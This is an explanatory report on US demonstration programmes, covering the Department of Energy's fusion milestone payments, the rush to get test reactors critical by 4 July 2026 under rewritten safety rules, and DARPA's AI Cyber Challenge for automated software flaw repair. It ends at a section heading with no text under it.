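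The department and the companies agreed on a first set of milestones within about two months. They then took until June 2024 to agree on the other terms, and Hsu and colleagues blame the department's contracting habits for most of the delay. The law allowed flexible terms, but fewer than three officials in the department had the authority to sign this kind of agreement. The contracting staff started from the department's standard terms because they expected this to speed up approval.

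Patents caused the worst dispute. The government usually gets a licence to use any invention that results from research it funds. It may also have "march-in rights" to make the owner license the invention to others, for example if the owner fails to bring it to market. The department designed its standard terms for projects in which it pays 80% to 100% of the cost. Some of the fusion companies were spending about ten times as much private money as federal money, and they wanted the payments to work like prizes, with almost no conditions.

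After six months the two sides were deadlocked. The eight companies had begun to negotiate as a group, which the department's lawyers disliked, and Hsu asked the Secretary of Energy's office to intervene. A White House event on 6 June 2024 gave both sides a deadline. The final agreements narrowed the government's licence and excluded commercial use from it. They also replaced march-in rights with a weaker conditional licence that depends on whether the company deploys its pilot plant commercially.

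Even these terms led many companies to narrow their technical milestones, and some to drop milestones altogether, to avoid giving the government a claim on future inventions. A company can still do the same research outside the programme, so a narrower milestone need not slow it down, but the department's experts then check less of its work. The company also has most reason to hold back the parts that might produce valuable patents, which may be the parts investors and rivals would most like to see tested.

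Hsu and colleagues suggest that the government's rights to inventions should depend on how much of the work it pays for. This would probably bring more research into the programme, but it would also leave the public with fewer rights to inventions it had helped to fund. Hsu and colleagues have a financial interest in companies that would benefit from the change.

GAO independently found that patents caused a large part of the delay. Two of the eight outside parties it interviewed were from companies that had not applied because the government might keep an interest in their inventions. One added that the awards were small compared with the private money it had already raised. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these views were, but they suggest that the terms discouraged some companies from applying, as well as narrowing the winners' milestones.

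The delay also gives some evidence about whether the payments caused the companies' early progress. Many companies had finished or nearly finished many of their early milestones by the time they signed. The prospect of payment may have encouraged them, but they had done this work with private money and without a signed promise that the department would pay.

### What the department has verified

The U.S. Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025) lists the first results, which included both computer models and hardware. Realta Fusion modelled a machine intended to reach a Q of at least 5. Focused Energy modelled a fuel target for lasers and showed that it could focus a beam of ions. Thea Energy built and operated a single superconducting magnet coil of the type it wants to use throughout its plant.

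Commonwealth Fusion Systems later tested a full production magnet for SPARC, the tokamak it is building, for about a month under operating conditions. The Department of Energy approved the milestone and paid the company $8 million, according to the company's article *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy*. The company has received $9.7 million from the programme in total.

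In January 2026 Thea Energy (2026) announced that it was the first company to have its pilot-plant design certified. By September the department had told most of the eight companies that they had completed their designs and roadmaps. Four had published sets of papers about their designs in scientific journals.

The public can see much less of these tests than of DARPA's races, where anyone could check how far a vehicle had driven. The department requires measurable targets but usually keeps them confidential to protect the companies. An outsider can learn that a magnet passed, but often not how difficult the test was. Investors without access to a company's data therefore have to trust the department's reviewers.

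### Public money beside private money

By September 2026 less than a tenth of the money that Congress had authorised had reached the companies, on figures from Hsu and colleagues.

| Stage | Amount | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Congress authorised, for 2021 to 2027 | $415 million | |
| Congress appropriated, up to 2026 | $200 million | 48% |
| The department obligated (committed in agreements) | $115.1 million | 58% |
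| The department paid | $36.5 million | 32% |

The eight companies had meanwhile raised about $5,288 million in private equity, money that investors exchange for a share of a company. The federal commitment is small beside it:

115.1 ÷ 5,288 ≈ 2.2%

The money actually paid comes to only 0.7%. NASA, by comparison, covered nearly half of what SpaceX spent on its cargo demonstrations.

There was $46 of private money for every federal dollar committed. This ratio reflects how small the programme is relative to private investment, so it is not evidence that the programme succeeded. If the department had committed half as much and investors had behaved the same way, the ratio would have doubled to $92.

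The ratio also can't be used to tell how much private investment the programme caused. If the department's approval persuaded investors to provide 1% of the $5.3 billion, and they would otherwise have kept that money, the programme attracted $53 million, which is more than it has paid out. But the private total, and therefore the ratio, could be the same if the approval persuaded nobody.

Much of the private money came before the programme could have had much influence. Commonwealth had raised more than $2 billion before it joined, well over a third of the eight companies' total. GAO reports that private funding for fusion stayed mostly below $300 million a year until 2020 and then jumped to more than $3 billion in fiscal year 2022. The department opened the competition eight days before that fiscal year ended and named the winners eight months after it ended. The 2020 law may have encouraged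 some investors, but they could not have known which companies would win.

A fairer comparison counts only money raised after the U.S. Department of Energy chose the companies. Hsu and colleagues put that amount at more than 25 times the federal commitment, or more than seven times without Commonwealth. The department made a similar comparison in January 2025, when the eight companies had raised $350 million since their selection and it had committed $46 million, and concluded that the programme "acts as a catalyst".

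These figures still don't show how much the companies would have raised without the programme, and the selection process makes that harder to estimate. The department based 30% of each applicant's score on its business and finances, and it required the winners to prove that they had enough capital. It therefore chose companies that were likely to raise money anyway. Stanciuc put total private investment in fusion at more than $13 billion by June 2026, so more than half of it went to companies other than the eight in the programme, some of them in other countries.

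Hsu and colleagues accept that the programme cannot be shown to have caused the investment. They say the high ratio may show that a little public money attracted a lot of private money, but they also take it as a sign that the payments are too small to influence a company's decisions. Each explanation could be true of some of the eight companies, which is a good reason not to treat them as one group.

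### Commonwealth and the smaller companies

| Company | Approach | Federal money obligated | Private equity | Federal as a share of private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Tokamak | $33.1 million | $3,908 million | 0.8% |
| Zap Energy | Electric current that squeezes the plasma | $17.8 million | $324 million | 5.5% |
| Thea Energy | Stellarator, an alternative ring-shaped machine | $13.7 million | $130 million | 10.5% |
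| Xcimer Energy | Lasers | $13.5 million | $165 million | 8.2% |
| Realta Fusion | Mirror, a tube with strong magnets at each end | $12.5 million | $45 million | 27.8% |
| Type One Energy | Stellarator | $9.5 million | $175 million | 5.4% |
| Tokamak Energy | Tokamak | $7.5 million | $274 million | 2.7% |
| Focused Energy | Lasers | $7.5 million | $267 million | 2.8% |

The dollar figures come from Hsu and colleagues, who took the equity totals from a website that Wurzel founded. The paper gives the federal share as 0.5% for Commonwealth and 18% for Realta, but the percentages shown here, calculated from the paper's own dollar figures, are higher.

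Commonwealth accounts for nearly three-quarters of the private money and is the company least likely to have been affected by the programme. It raised another $1 billion after its magnet test, 125 times the $8 million the department paid for the result. Its investors had already put in more than $2 billion without the department's approval. Hsu and colleagues agree that the programme has had less effect on Commonwealth's fundraising than on that of younger companies. Commonwealth argues that the programme could catalyse fusion development if the government made it much larger. The company would gain from a larger programme, but its argument also implies that the present one is too small to help a firm of its size much.

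The department's certification more likely made a difference to Thea than to Commonwealth. Thea announced a $100 million funding round four months after the department certified its design, according to *Thea Energy Raises $100 Million in New Funding to Advance Fusion Technology* (Proctor, 2026). That round provided most of the $130 million the company has raised. As a young company with an unusual design, Thea needed a credible reviewer more than Commonwealth did.

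But investors may have responded to the design itself rather than the certificate. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare Thea with a similar company that made similar progress without the department's review. Without that comparison, the only evidence from Thea that the certificate influenced investors is the timing, which is weak evidence.

Realta may benefit from the federal money itself. The department has committed more than a quarter of what the company has raised from investors, although Realta had received only $3.1 million by September 2026. A payment of that size can give a small company a few more months to reach its next result or find another investor.

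### Companies that wanted the review without the money

Hsu and colleagues think the programme's main benefit so far has been expert validation. Few investors can judge a claim about plasma physics, but the department can assemble reviewers from the national laboratories and universities who can. Those reviewers also give the companies free advice. One company found that preparing its preconceptual design helped it identify the research it still needed and answer investors' questions.

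Department officials told GAO much the same thing, saying that their vetting made the chosen companies more credible and increased investors' confidence. This adds little independent support, because GAO was reporting the opinion of the agency that ran the programme.

The companies' own behaviour is more persuasive. Some asked to join the programme without payment. They would have negotiated milestones and submitted to the same reviews, but avoided most of the paperwork and conditions that made the paid agreements so troublesome. They presumably thought that passing the reviews would be worth something, but their requests do not show how much, because the unpaid arrangement would also have been less burdensome.

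The department considered this arrangement for the two applicants it had ranked just below the eight winners, but its officials could not get approval. Congress had authorised a programme of payments, and there were doubts about whether the department could spend staff time on companies it was not funding. Hsu and colleagues suggest that Congress could change the law to allow this.

Such a change would also make the programme easier to evaluate. If some companies received reviews and payments and others received only reviews, comparing their later fundraising would give a rough idea of what the payments added. Evaluators can already make a small comparison of another kind using the two applicants just below the cut-off, because the department thought they deserved funding but had no money left for them.

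The department struggled to find enough reviewers without a conflict of interest to validate milestones, because many of the best already work with one of the companies. Several companies complained that reviewers asked broad questions that went beyond the agreed milestone. Reviews, payments and changes to agreements often took months rather than weeks, which makes a certificate less useful to a company trying to close a funding round.

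### Whether the programme needs more money

Hsu and colleagues argue that the programme needs about ten times its present funding. The leading companies now want to build machines that cost a billion dollars or more, and investors want each company to receive hundreds of millions in public money. NASA had its $500 million available from the start, whereas the fusion programme depends on a new appropriation every year. Companies and officials therefore cannot be sure how much money there will be for the milestones they are negotiating.

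GAO was more concerned about planning. It found that the department had identified risks to commercial fusion in its strategy but had not explained how or when it would deal with them. Efforts aimed directly at commercialisation, including the milestone programme, received only 1.2% of the main fusion office's commitments between 2020 and 2023. Officials told GAO that the share was small largely because the technology was immature.

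Tritium illustrates their point. The world's supply is far too small for a fleet of power plants, so each plant will probably have to make its own in a "breeding blanket" around the plasma. Nobody has demonstrated one on a large scale. Public research on a missing component that several companies need could help all of them, including those outside the programme. Larger payments to individual companies would be more useful where the remaining problem is specific to one design.

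### The position in late 2026

The department planned for the first phase to last 18 months, but in September 2026, almost 28 months after signing, many of the companies were still negotiating milestones for the second phase. One of them, Xcimer, reached an agreement soon afterwards. World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026) reported in October that the company could earn up to $30.5 million, more than twice its earlier commitment. Xcimer's next work includes testing full-scale subsystems, and it hopes to supply electricity to the grid in the mid-2030s.

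The department has also tried to avoid another year of negotiation. In June 2025 it offered $10 million for new companies and $15 million for research to support them or the original eight. Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) reported that new companies would have to accept the patent terms that the first eight had won. Applicants had about three weeks to submit full proposals.

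In June 2026 the department published a final fusion roadmap meant to support pilot plants in the mid-2030s (Jamison, 2026, *DOE Unveils Finalized National Fusion Energy Roadmap to Advance Commercial Deployment*). When the department opened the milestone competition in 2022, it had hoped that the most advanced companies would be operating plants by the early 2030s. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*). Smaller awards continue outside the milestone programme, including a set announced in November that pairs fusion companies with national laboratories and universities (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2026, *DOE's Office of Science Announces $8.5 Million for Innovative Fusion Energy*).

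The department is also paying for an outside evaluation, described in the National Academies' *Accelerating the Path to U.S. Fusion Power*, which will assess the programme's effectiveness and the advantages and drawbacks of milestone payments. The committee, which the National Academies were still forming, plans to consult the department, the companies, their investors and others who took part. Almost all of them have a stake in the findings, so the study would be much more informative if the committee also examined the applicants that the department turned down and the companies that chose not to apply.

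## Test reactors and the deadline of 4 July 2026

In 2005 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to have a prototype of a new kind of nuclear plant producing electricity or hydrogen by 2021. The department never built it. The executive order of May 2025 set a much easier target, requiring only a self-sustaining chain reaction, and four reactors met it by 4 July 2026. To meet the date, the department rewrote its safety rules, and nuclear experts disagree about how much that matters.

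### The prototype that Congress wanted by 2021

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created the Next Generation Nuclear Plant project. The United States Code's *Project establishment* (2014) defines its goal as designing, building and operating a prototype plant to make electricity, hydrogen or both. The Code's *Project timelines and authorization of appropriations* (2014) required the Secretary of Energy to start operating the plant by 30 September 2021 or send Congress a report setting another date. Congress authorised $1.25 billion for the first ten years.

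The department chose a reactor cooled by helium, which would leave the core at 700°C or more. Chemical plants could use that heat instead of burning natural gas. In June 2011 the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee (2011), a group of outside experts, told the department it saw no technological barrier to continuing, but advised against starting the full second phase, which covered final design, licensing and construction. That October the department told Congress it would not go ahead until circumstances changed.

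Cost sharing was one of the main obstacles. Under the 2005 act, companies generally had to pay at least 20% of the cost of applied research and 50% of the cost of a demonstration. GAO's *Advanced Reactor Research* (2014) reports that the department and an alliance of interested companies could not agree on which rate applied to which work, or when the companies had to pay. The alliance wanted its share calculated over the whole project, with the government paying most of the early costs and the companies most of the later ones. It argued that paying a fixed share every year would expose companies to heavy losses if regulators refused a licence or Congress stopped providing money.

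Suppose the partners spend $900 million before regulators reject the design. If they split each year's costs equally, the companies lose $450 million. If the companies pay only 20% at first and make up the difference later, they lose $180 million and the government loses $720 million. The companies pay half the cost of a completed plant under either plan, so the disagreement was largely about how much each side would lose if the project failed early.

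The law did not require equal annual payments. The advisory committee pointed out that the Secretary could change the size and timing of the companies' share, and recommended raising it as the risks fell. Department officials told GAO that they had not fully considered the alliance's plan because the project had already stalled for lack of money and because of other priorities.

A deal on cost sharing would probably not have been enough to get the prototype built. The federal share could have reached $2 billion, and the alliance's plan needed between $170 million and $330 million a year for the first six years, but the department's programme for advanced reactor concepts received about $60 million in 2014. Congress had also required the department to build the prototype at Idaho National Laboratory, far from any factory that could use the heat. Natural gas was cheap, and no potential customer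 would commit to paying half the annual cost of a first plant. Congress had set a date without securing the money to meet it, as it had with the fusion machines it ordered in 1980.

GAO recommended in 2014 that the department write a strategy for restarting the project and give Congress a new date for choosing the design. The department replied that industry was not committed enough to justify going further. GAO later closed both recommendations as not implemented.

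The project may still have helped later companies through its research on TRISO fuel, which seals uranium inside tiny coated particles. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) found that the department's larger programmes had not led to any new reactor design being deployed in the United States, but it called TRISO the "crown jewel" of their work on advanced fuels. Antares, the first company to meet the 2026 deadline, used TRISO fuel and so plausibly benefited from the earlier research, though its use of the fuel does not show how much.

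### A different regulator instead of money

President Trump signed the executive order *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 May 2025. It required the Secretary of Energy to approve at least three reactors in a new pilot programme, but reaching criticality by 4 July 2026 was only a goal. The deadline was the 250th anniversary of American independence and had no technical significance.

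The executive order left 407 days to meet the deadline of 4 July 2026. Elsewhere, it allowed up to two years between a complete application and a working test reactor at the Department of Energy's own sites. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, said research reactors typically take at least two years to build once construction begins. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, an NPR investigation, quotes her as calling the schedule more than aggressive.

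The department offered the companies a way to build test reactors without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that has licensed commercial reactors since 1975, but it offered no funding. The department had kept the power to regulate its own reactors, and the pilot programme extended that power to private designs, including some outside its laboratories. In August 2025 the department selected 11 designs from 10 companies.

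The legal argument for this depends on the reactors' purpose. By law, the NRC's authority covers reactors that demonstrate whether a design is suitable for commercial use. The order classifies the pilot reactors as research because they will not produce commercial electricity, and states their purpose as establishing "fundamental technological viability". Yet the order is also meant to bring advanced reactors into domestic production as soon as possible, and the companies present their tests as steps towards selling power plants. The argument is easier to accept for a brief physics test than for a reactor that closely resembles the commercial product.

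### What criticality does and does not test

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split further nuclei. Engineers describe the chain reaction with a ratio called k:

k = number of nuclei split in one generation ÷ number split in the generation before

If k is 0.99, a chain that begins with 1,000 splits falls to about 366 after 100 generations and eventually dies out. If k is exactly 1, the number stays at 1,000 and the reactor is critical. A power plant is critical whenever it runs steadily, so the word does not suggest danger here as it does in everyday speech.

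A reactor can be critical at almost any power, because k measures whether the reaction is steady, not how large it is. A test reactor running steadily at 10 watts of heat has a k of 1, and so does a plant steadily generating 10 megawatts of electricity. If the plant turns a third of its heat into electricity, it has to produce 30 megawatts of heat, three million times as much as the test reactor.

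Engineers call a test at the low end of this range "zero-power". According to New Atlas, such a test checks the computer models of the core, its geometry and the performance of its control rods, and does not need coolant to flow. It is a normal early step for a new reactor, but it does not test a plant's cooling, endurance or cost.

### The four reactors that met the date

| Reactor | Criticality in 2026 | Department programme | Design |
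|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Reactor Pilot Program | Sodium heat pipes carry heat from TRISO fuel; forerunner of the company's R1 |
| Valar Atomics Ward 250 | Mid-June | Reactor Pilot Program | High-temperature gas reactor, small enough to travel by aircraft |
| Deployable Energy Unity | Announced 1 July | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad | Gas-cooled reactor, planned to generate 1 megawatt of electricity |
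| Aalo Atomics test reactor | 4 July | Reactor Pilot Program | Sodium-cooled, with a full-scale core for a planned 10-megawatt plant |

All four tests were at zero power. The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated the fourth as having exceeded the president's goal, which was correct as to the number of reactors. It had already declared the goal met when Unity became the third reactor to reach criticality, although Unity was not in the pilot programme named in the order. The department had approved Unity through the Launch Pad, a follow-on scheme that began in March 2026. The third pilot reactor, Aalo's, reached criticality at 00:20 on 4 July, the day of the deadline.

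The order also described a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories, but Antares and Aalo ran their tests at Idaho National Laboratory. These departures from the wording matter less than the choice of criticality as the target, because running the same tests elsewhere would have revealed little more about the reactors.

The companies did more than confirm known physics. Aalo built its reactor building, safety programmes and fuel assemblies, and went from breaking ground to criticality in eight months. Its president, Yasir Arafat, said that "the hardest problem in nuclear was never the physics" and that the country had forgotten how to build. If Arafat is right, the tests were useful mainly for showing that small companies could obtain fuel, build a core and get permission to run it. They showed much less about the reactors' performance, because they mainly measured physics.

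A more informative target would have required a result that engineers could not predict so confidently and that customers or regulators needed to know. For example, the order could have required each reactor to run at full power for 30 days or to shut down safely after losing coolant flow. Deployable plans similar tests for its Unity reactor, and World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026) lists changes in output, inherent safety and full-power operation among them. Such tests would have taken longer, and a president who wanted a result by the anniversary had good reason to prefer criticality.

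Aalo has started work on a second reactor, which it plans to use in 2027 to generate electricity for a data centre at its Idaho site, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). Aalo met the deadline with a zero-power version of this reactor. Experts told Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, that small reactors could take years to supply a meaningful amount of electricity.

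### How the department changed its safety rules

The department must publish a proposal and invite comments before changing its safety regulations, but it can rewrite its internal safety directives, called orders, without consulting the public. In the second half of 2025, officials, mostly at Idaho National Laboratory, rewrote more than a dozen of these orders for the new reactors. They gave the new versions to the companies but did not publish them until a month after NPR revealed that they existed.

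Brumfiel compared the old and new versions and found that the department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. The changes included:

| Subject | Earlier requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | Keep doses as far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | The department removed this principle |
| Critical safety systems | Assign an engineer to be responsible for each system | The department removed this requirement |
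| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protection of water supplies | Use the best available technology | The department removed this requirement |
| Security | Seven directives totalling more than 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |

About 30 of the department's experts reviewed the designs, with help from about a dozen NRC staff on loan. The NRC itself only advised. In November 2025 the department asked universities for volunteers to speed up the reviews, according to NPR's report *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (Michigan Public, 2025). The department said it was finding out whether academics had skills that could supplement those of its staff.

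Each company also had a "concierge team" to move its application along. The team was drawn from the Secretary's office and others and reported directly to the Secretary, so senior officials could have pressed reviewers to hurry. There is no record that they did. But Seth Cohen, a department lawyer responsible for carrying out the order, told companies in June 2025 that safety officials would do whatever was needed to ensure that the government did not stop the companies from reaching criticality by the deadline.

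### Needless delay or weaker scrutiny

Supporters of the programme say the old system made it too hard to learn from real reactors. Isaiah Taylor, Valar's chief executive, argues that the NRC "is not built for R&D" and that data from working reactors will make later ones safer. Jordan Bramble of Antares points out that the department's laboratories have built and reviewed experimental reactors for decades. Delay is also expensive because a plant earns nothing until it operates.

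Some independent experts accept part of this argument. Huff said that regulators had often applied the principle of minimising radiation doses too strictly and that the principle was worth reconsidering. Dropping it could let companies use less concrete shielding and give workers longer shifts, which would reduce costs but might increase workers' doses. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that the principle had cost the industry money but did not think it had been a major problem.

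The Next Generation Nuclear Plant is some evidence that licensing rules can hold a project back. The advisory committee thought the department had chosen a poor licensing route, because it required a nearly complete design before the NRC would rule on the main safety questions. An older two-stage process would have let companies settle those questions with less money at risk. But the committee's proposed alternative would still have gone through the NRC, and the project also lacked customers, a suitable site and enough federal money.

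Critics object to the secrecy and the deadline as well as to particular changes. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until President Trump fired him in 2025, said that relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to win public trust. Huff wanted the department to open the changes to public discussion. Allison Macfarlane, another former NRC chair, said of the rushed programme, "This is how to have an accident." Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned that even a small reactor can leak radiation. He was particularly concerned about security because some of the designs use more highly enriched uranium, which thieves might want.

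The department maintained that safety was its top priority. Nick Touran, an independent nuclear consultant, said that smaller reactors have a less severe worst case. That is especially true at zero power. After a reactor that has run at high power shuts down, the radioactive material it has created keeps decaying and giving off heat, so the reactor needs cooling to avoid damage. A core that has run only at zero power contains very little of this material.

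The four tests are weak evidence that the faster reviews were adequate, because they hardly tested the systems that prevent a serious accident. The department also may not have needed all the changes to meet its deadline, since rules on radioactive waste and discharges matter much less for a reactor that produces almost none than for one that runs at full power. Hanson doubted that the cuts would even simplify the reviews, because detailed rules had told companies how to comply.

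The deadline influenced the timetable for rewriting the rules, since the order gave the department 90 days to revise its procedures. The deadline did not determine what to remove. Some of the cuts, such as those to security and radiation protection, reduced costs that the industry had complained about for years, and the administration might have made them without a deadline. The hurry made it harder for outsiders to challenge the cuts before the reviews began.

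The greater risk comes at commercial licensing. Under an agreement with the department, the NRC is to create a faster route to commercial licences for designs that the department has authorised and tested. The NRC said it "will build on that work, not repeat it", provided the safety analysis is sound. Macfarlane argues that the NRC must do its own analysis. Her objection is strongest for designs tested only at zero power, because a mistake in the department's review of the cooling system could carry over into many commercial reactors before any test exposed it. Reusing the department's calculations on the core would be easier to justify, because the criticality tests checked them directly.

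### Private money and the effect of the date

Investors had a reason to back new reactors with or without a government deadline, because technology companies wanted electricity for data centres. By December 2025, private and public investment in reactor development over recent years had passed $6 billion, according to one estimate reported by NPR. Antares had raised more than $140 million privately by the time of its test, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Antares achieves zero-power criticality at INL* (2026).

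The evidence that the programme increased private investment is weak. Neither figure separates money raised before the department chose the companies in August 2025 from money raised afterwards. Even a jump in fundraising after that date would be hard to attribute to the programme, because the order, like the fusion milestone programme, favoured companies that already had financial backing.

Some of the companies' commitments also came before their tests. Aalo had announced its fuel contracts and chosen a turbine supplier by March 2026, four months before its reactor reached criticality. The test result therefore could not have encouraged these decisions, though the prospect of faster approval may have.

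There is better, though still moderate, evidence that the deadline brought the tests forward. Four companies with different designs reached the same milestone within 30 days of one another, just before a date chosen for a national anniversary. Antares' reactor was the first new type to reach criticality at Idaho National Laboratory in more than 50 years. The companies were already developing reactors, and several might have run similar tests within a few years, but a common technical cause is unlikely to explain why they all finished so close together. Commercial plants may not arrive any sooner, because a company that hurries to build a zero-power version still has to build and license one that produces electricity.

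## DARPA's contest for AI that finds and repairs software flaws

In August 2025, DARPA held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Seven AI systems spent almost six days searching widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted in it. Working without human help, they found 54 of the 63 flaws between them and repaired 43. Six months later, AI companies' ordinary coding agents could repair about as many of the same flaws, although their task was easier because testers gave them a crash to start from for each flaw.

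DARPA ran the contest as a public demonstration programme built around an inducement prize, like its driverless-vehicle races, and was not carrying out a demonstration mandate. It did place one unusual obligation on the finalists, who had to publish their systems' code for anyone to use.

### The 2016 tournament between machines

DARPA had first tried automated software defence in its Cyber Grand Challenge, launched in 2013. In the final, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, computers spent 11 hours finding, exploiting and repairing flaws without human help. Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation* puts the audience at 5,000, many of them hackers in town for the DEF CON convention. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to join DEF CON's own hacking tournament.

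Mike Walker, who had launched the contest, said it gave "clear proof of principle" that computers could defend networks at machine speed. But the contest's programs were simplified and ran on a special operating system. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper on the system that won the later contest, describes the 2016 setting as contrived. Mayhem's win therefore did not show that the same methods would work on the software that hospitals and banks run.

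### Real programs with planted flaws

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 to find out whether large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and computer code, could help protect open-source software. Anyone may read, use and change this software, and much of the world's critical infrastructure depends on it. The contest used real open-source software.

Forty-two teams entered. At the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA awarded the top seven $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). The top three in the final won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per finalist, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

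Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. They had access to the organisers' database and all seven systems' code. Many of them belonged to the winning team and others to rival teams or the organisers, but they report the winner's failures as well as its successes.

The organisers chose 24 projects, including Wireshark, which engineers use to inspect network traffic, and several programs for medical data. They wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, imitating old ones, so that a model could not just reproduce a published repair. Of these flaws, 33 could be anywhere in a program, and the other 30 were in recent changes to the code. The organisers also sent the systems 13 warnings from ordinary scanning tools, five of them false, to test whether the systems could identify false alarms.

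Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on vast numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. The models read the code, suggested where a flaw might be and helped produce better inputs. When an input crashed the program, a model looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, checked that the crash no longer happened and usually ran the project's own tests. If any check failed, the model tried again.

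### Why a repair earned more than a discovery

| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that demonstrates a flaw, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a scanning tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking these answers to one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Answers submitted immediately earned full points, and those submitted at the last minute earned half. A system that found a flaw immediately scored 2 points, and repairing it immediately added 6, for a total of 8 before any points for a linking report.

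The organisers also reduced a team's points on each program according to how many of its answers there were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the reduction was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. Those figures fit this formula, where r is the share of correct answers:

Share of points kept = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

At r = 0.5: 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

At r = 0.4: 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

A team could thus experiment without much risk, but it lost points if it flooded the organisers with guesses.

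The organisers based the scoring weights on how much of a developer's time each answer would save or waste. The weights also mattered for safety, because anyone who learns of a flaw can use it, including an attacker who finds out before the software's owner does, while a repair mainly helps the people who run the software. If DARPA had paid only for finding flaws, the teams would have had reason to build better search tools and leave the repairs to others.

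There is good evidence that the scoring weights influenced the teams. In *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*, Team Atlanta writes that it needed a strong repair system to win because a repair earned six points and a discovery earned two. The team built eight separate repair agents. The contest also required less attacking than the 2016 tournament, because teams had to make a program fail but not take control of it or attack a rival.

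A system usually has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so every finalist also built a capable search tool. DARPA's release requirement made these tools public along with the repair systems.

### What the seven systems achieved

| Team | Final score | Prize money, semifinal and final | What affected its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $6 million | Kept scoring in all seven phases |
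| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $5 million | Stopped making progress after the third phase |
| Theori | 210.7 | $3.5 million | Stopped making progress after the fourth phase and lost 16.3 points for wrong answers |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | $2 million | Lost 13.5 points for wrong answers |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $2 million | Set its budget for language models incorrectly |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $2 million | Lost most of its repair points to a bug in its submission software |
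| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $2 million | Ran out of memory on its main computer and stopped working |

Differences in reliability explain most of the gap between first and second place. Zhang and colleagues think Trail of Bits and Theori probably stalled on Wireshark, whose test files filled about a terabyte of disk space. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, wrote afterwards that the contest had demanded extreme engineering reliability as well as new ideas.

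Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because Theori lost more points for wrong answers. Before penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. The penalties cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. Before the organisers released any data, Trail of Bits (2025) had guessed that penalties made the difference.

The official totals combine all seven systems, so no single system repaired 43 planted flaws. The 43 repairs are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found. DARPA's announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

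At the semifinal, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. At the final a year later, they found 86% and repaired 68%. Better systems explain part of the improvement. The semifinal rules gave a team credit for a repair only if it had also demonstrated the flaw, and the organisers dropped that requirement for the final. AI companies had also released stronger models in the meantime.

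DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" could be any of the four kinds of answer, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models. Dividing that by the 54 distinct flaws they repaired, 43 planted and 11 real, gives a higher figure:

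359,000 ÷ 54 ≈ $6,600 per repaired flaw

That figure is fairer to compare with a bounty, but it leaves out the teams' two years of labour. It also includes the cost of seven systems doing much of the same work, which a single user would not have to pay.

The contest used real programs, so the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18 of these and said the teams had supplied repairs for 11, all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with repairs for 12. Every team found at least one. These discoveries are the best evidence that the systems could do more than find and repair flaws planted by the organisers.

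The planted flaws were not especially hard. In a laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general coding agent running a model from early 2025, correctly repaired 33 when they gave it the crashes. They concluded that a system that reliably applied such standard methods would have finished in the top three. The final therefore tested whether a system could keep working on awkward real software, which matters to users, more than it tested the limits of AI.

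With the help of language models, six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the laboratory fuzzing had missed. Many were in programs that accept only inputs in a strict format. Fuzzing's random alterations rarely produce such inputs, but a language model can work out the format by reading the code.

### Repairs that pass every test and are still wrong

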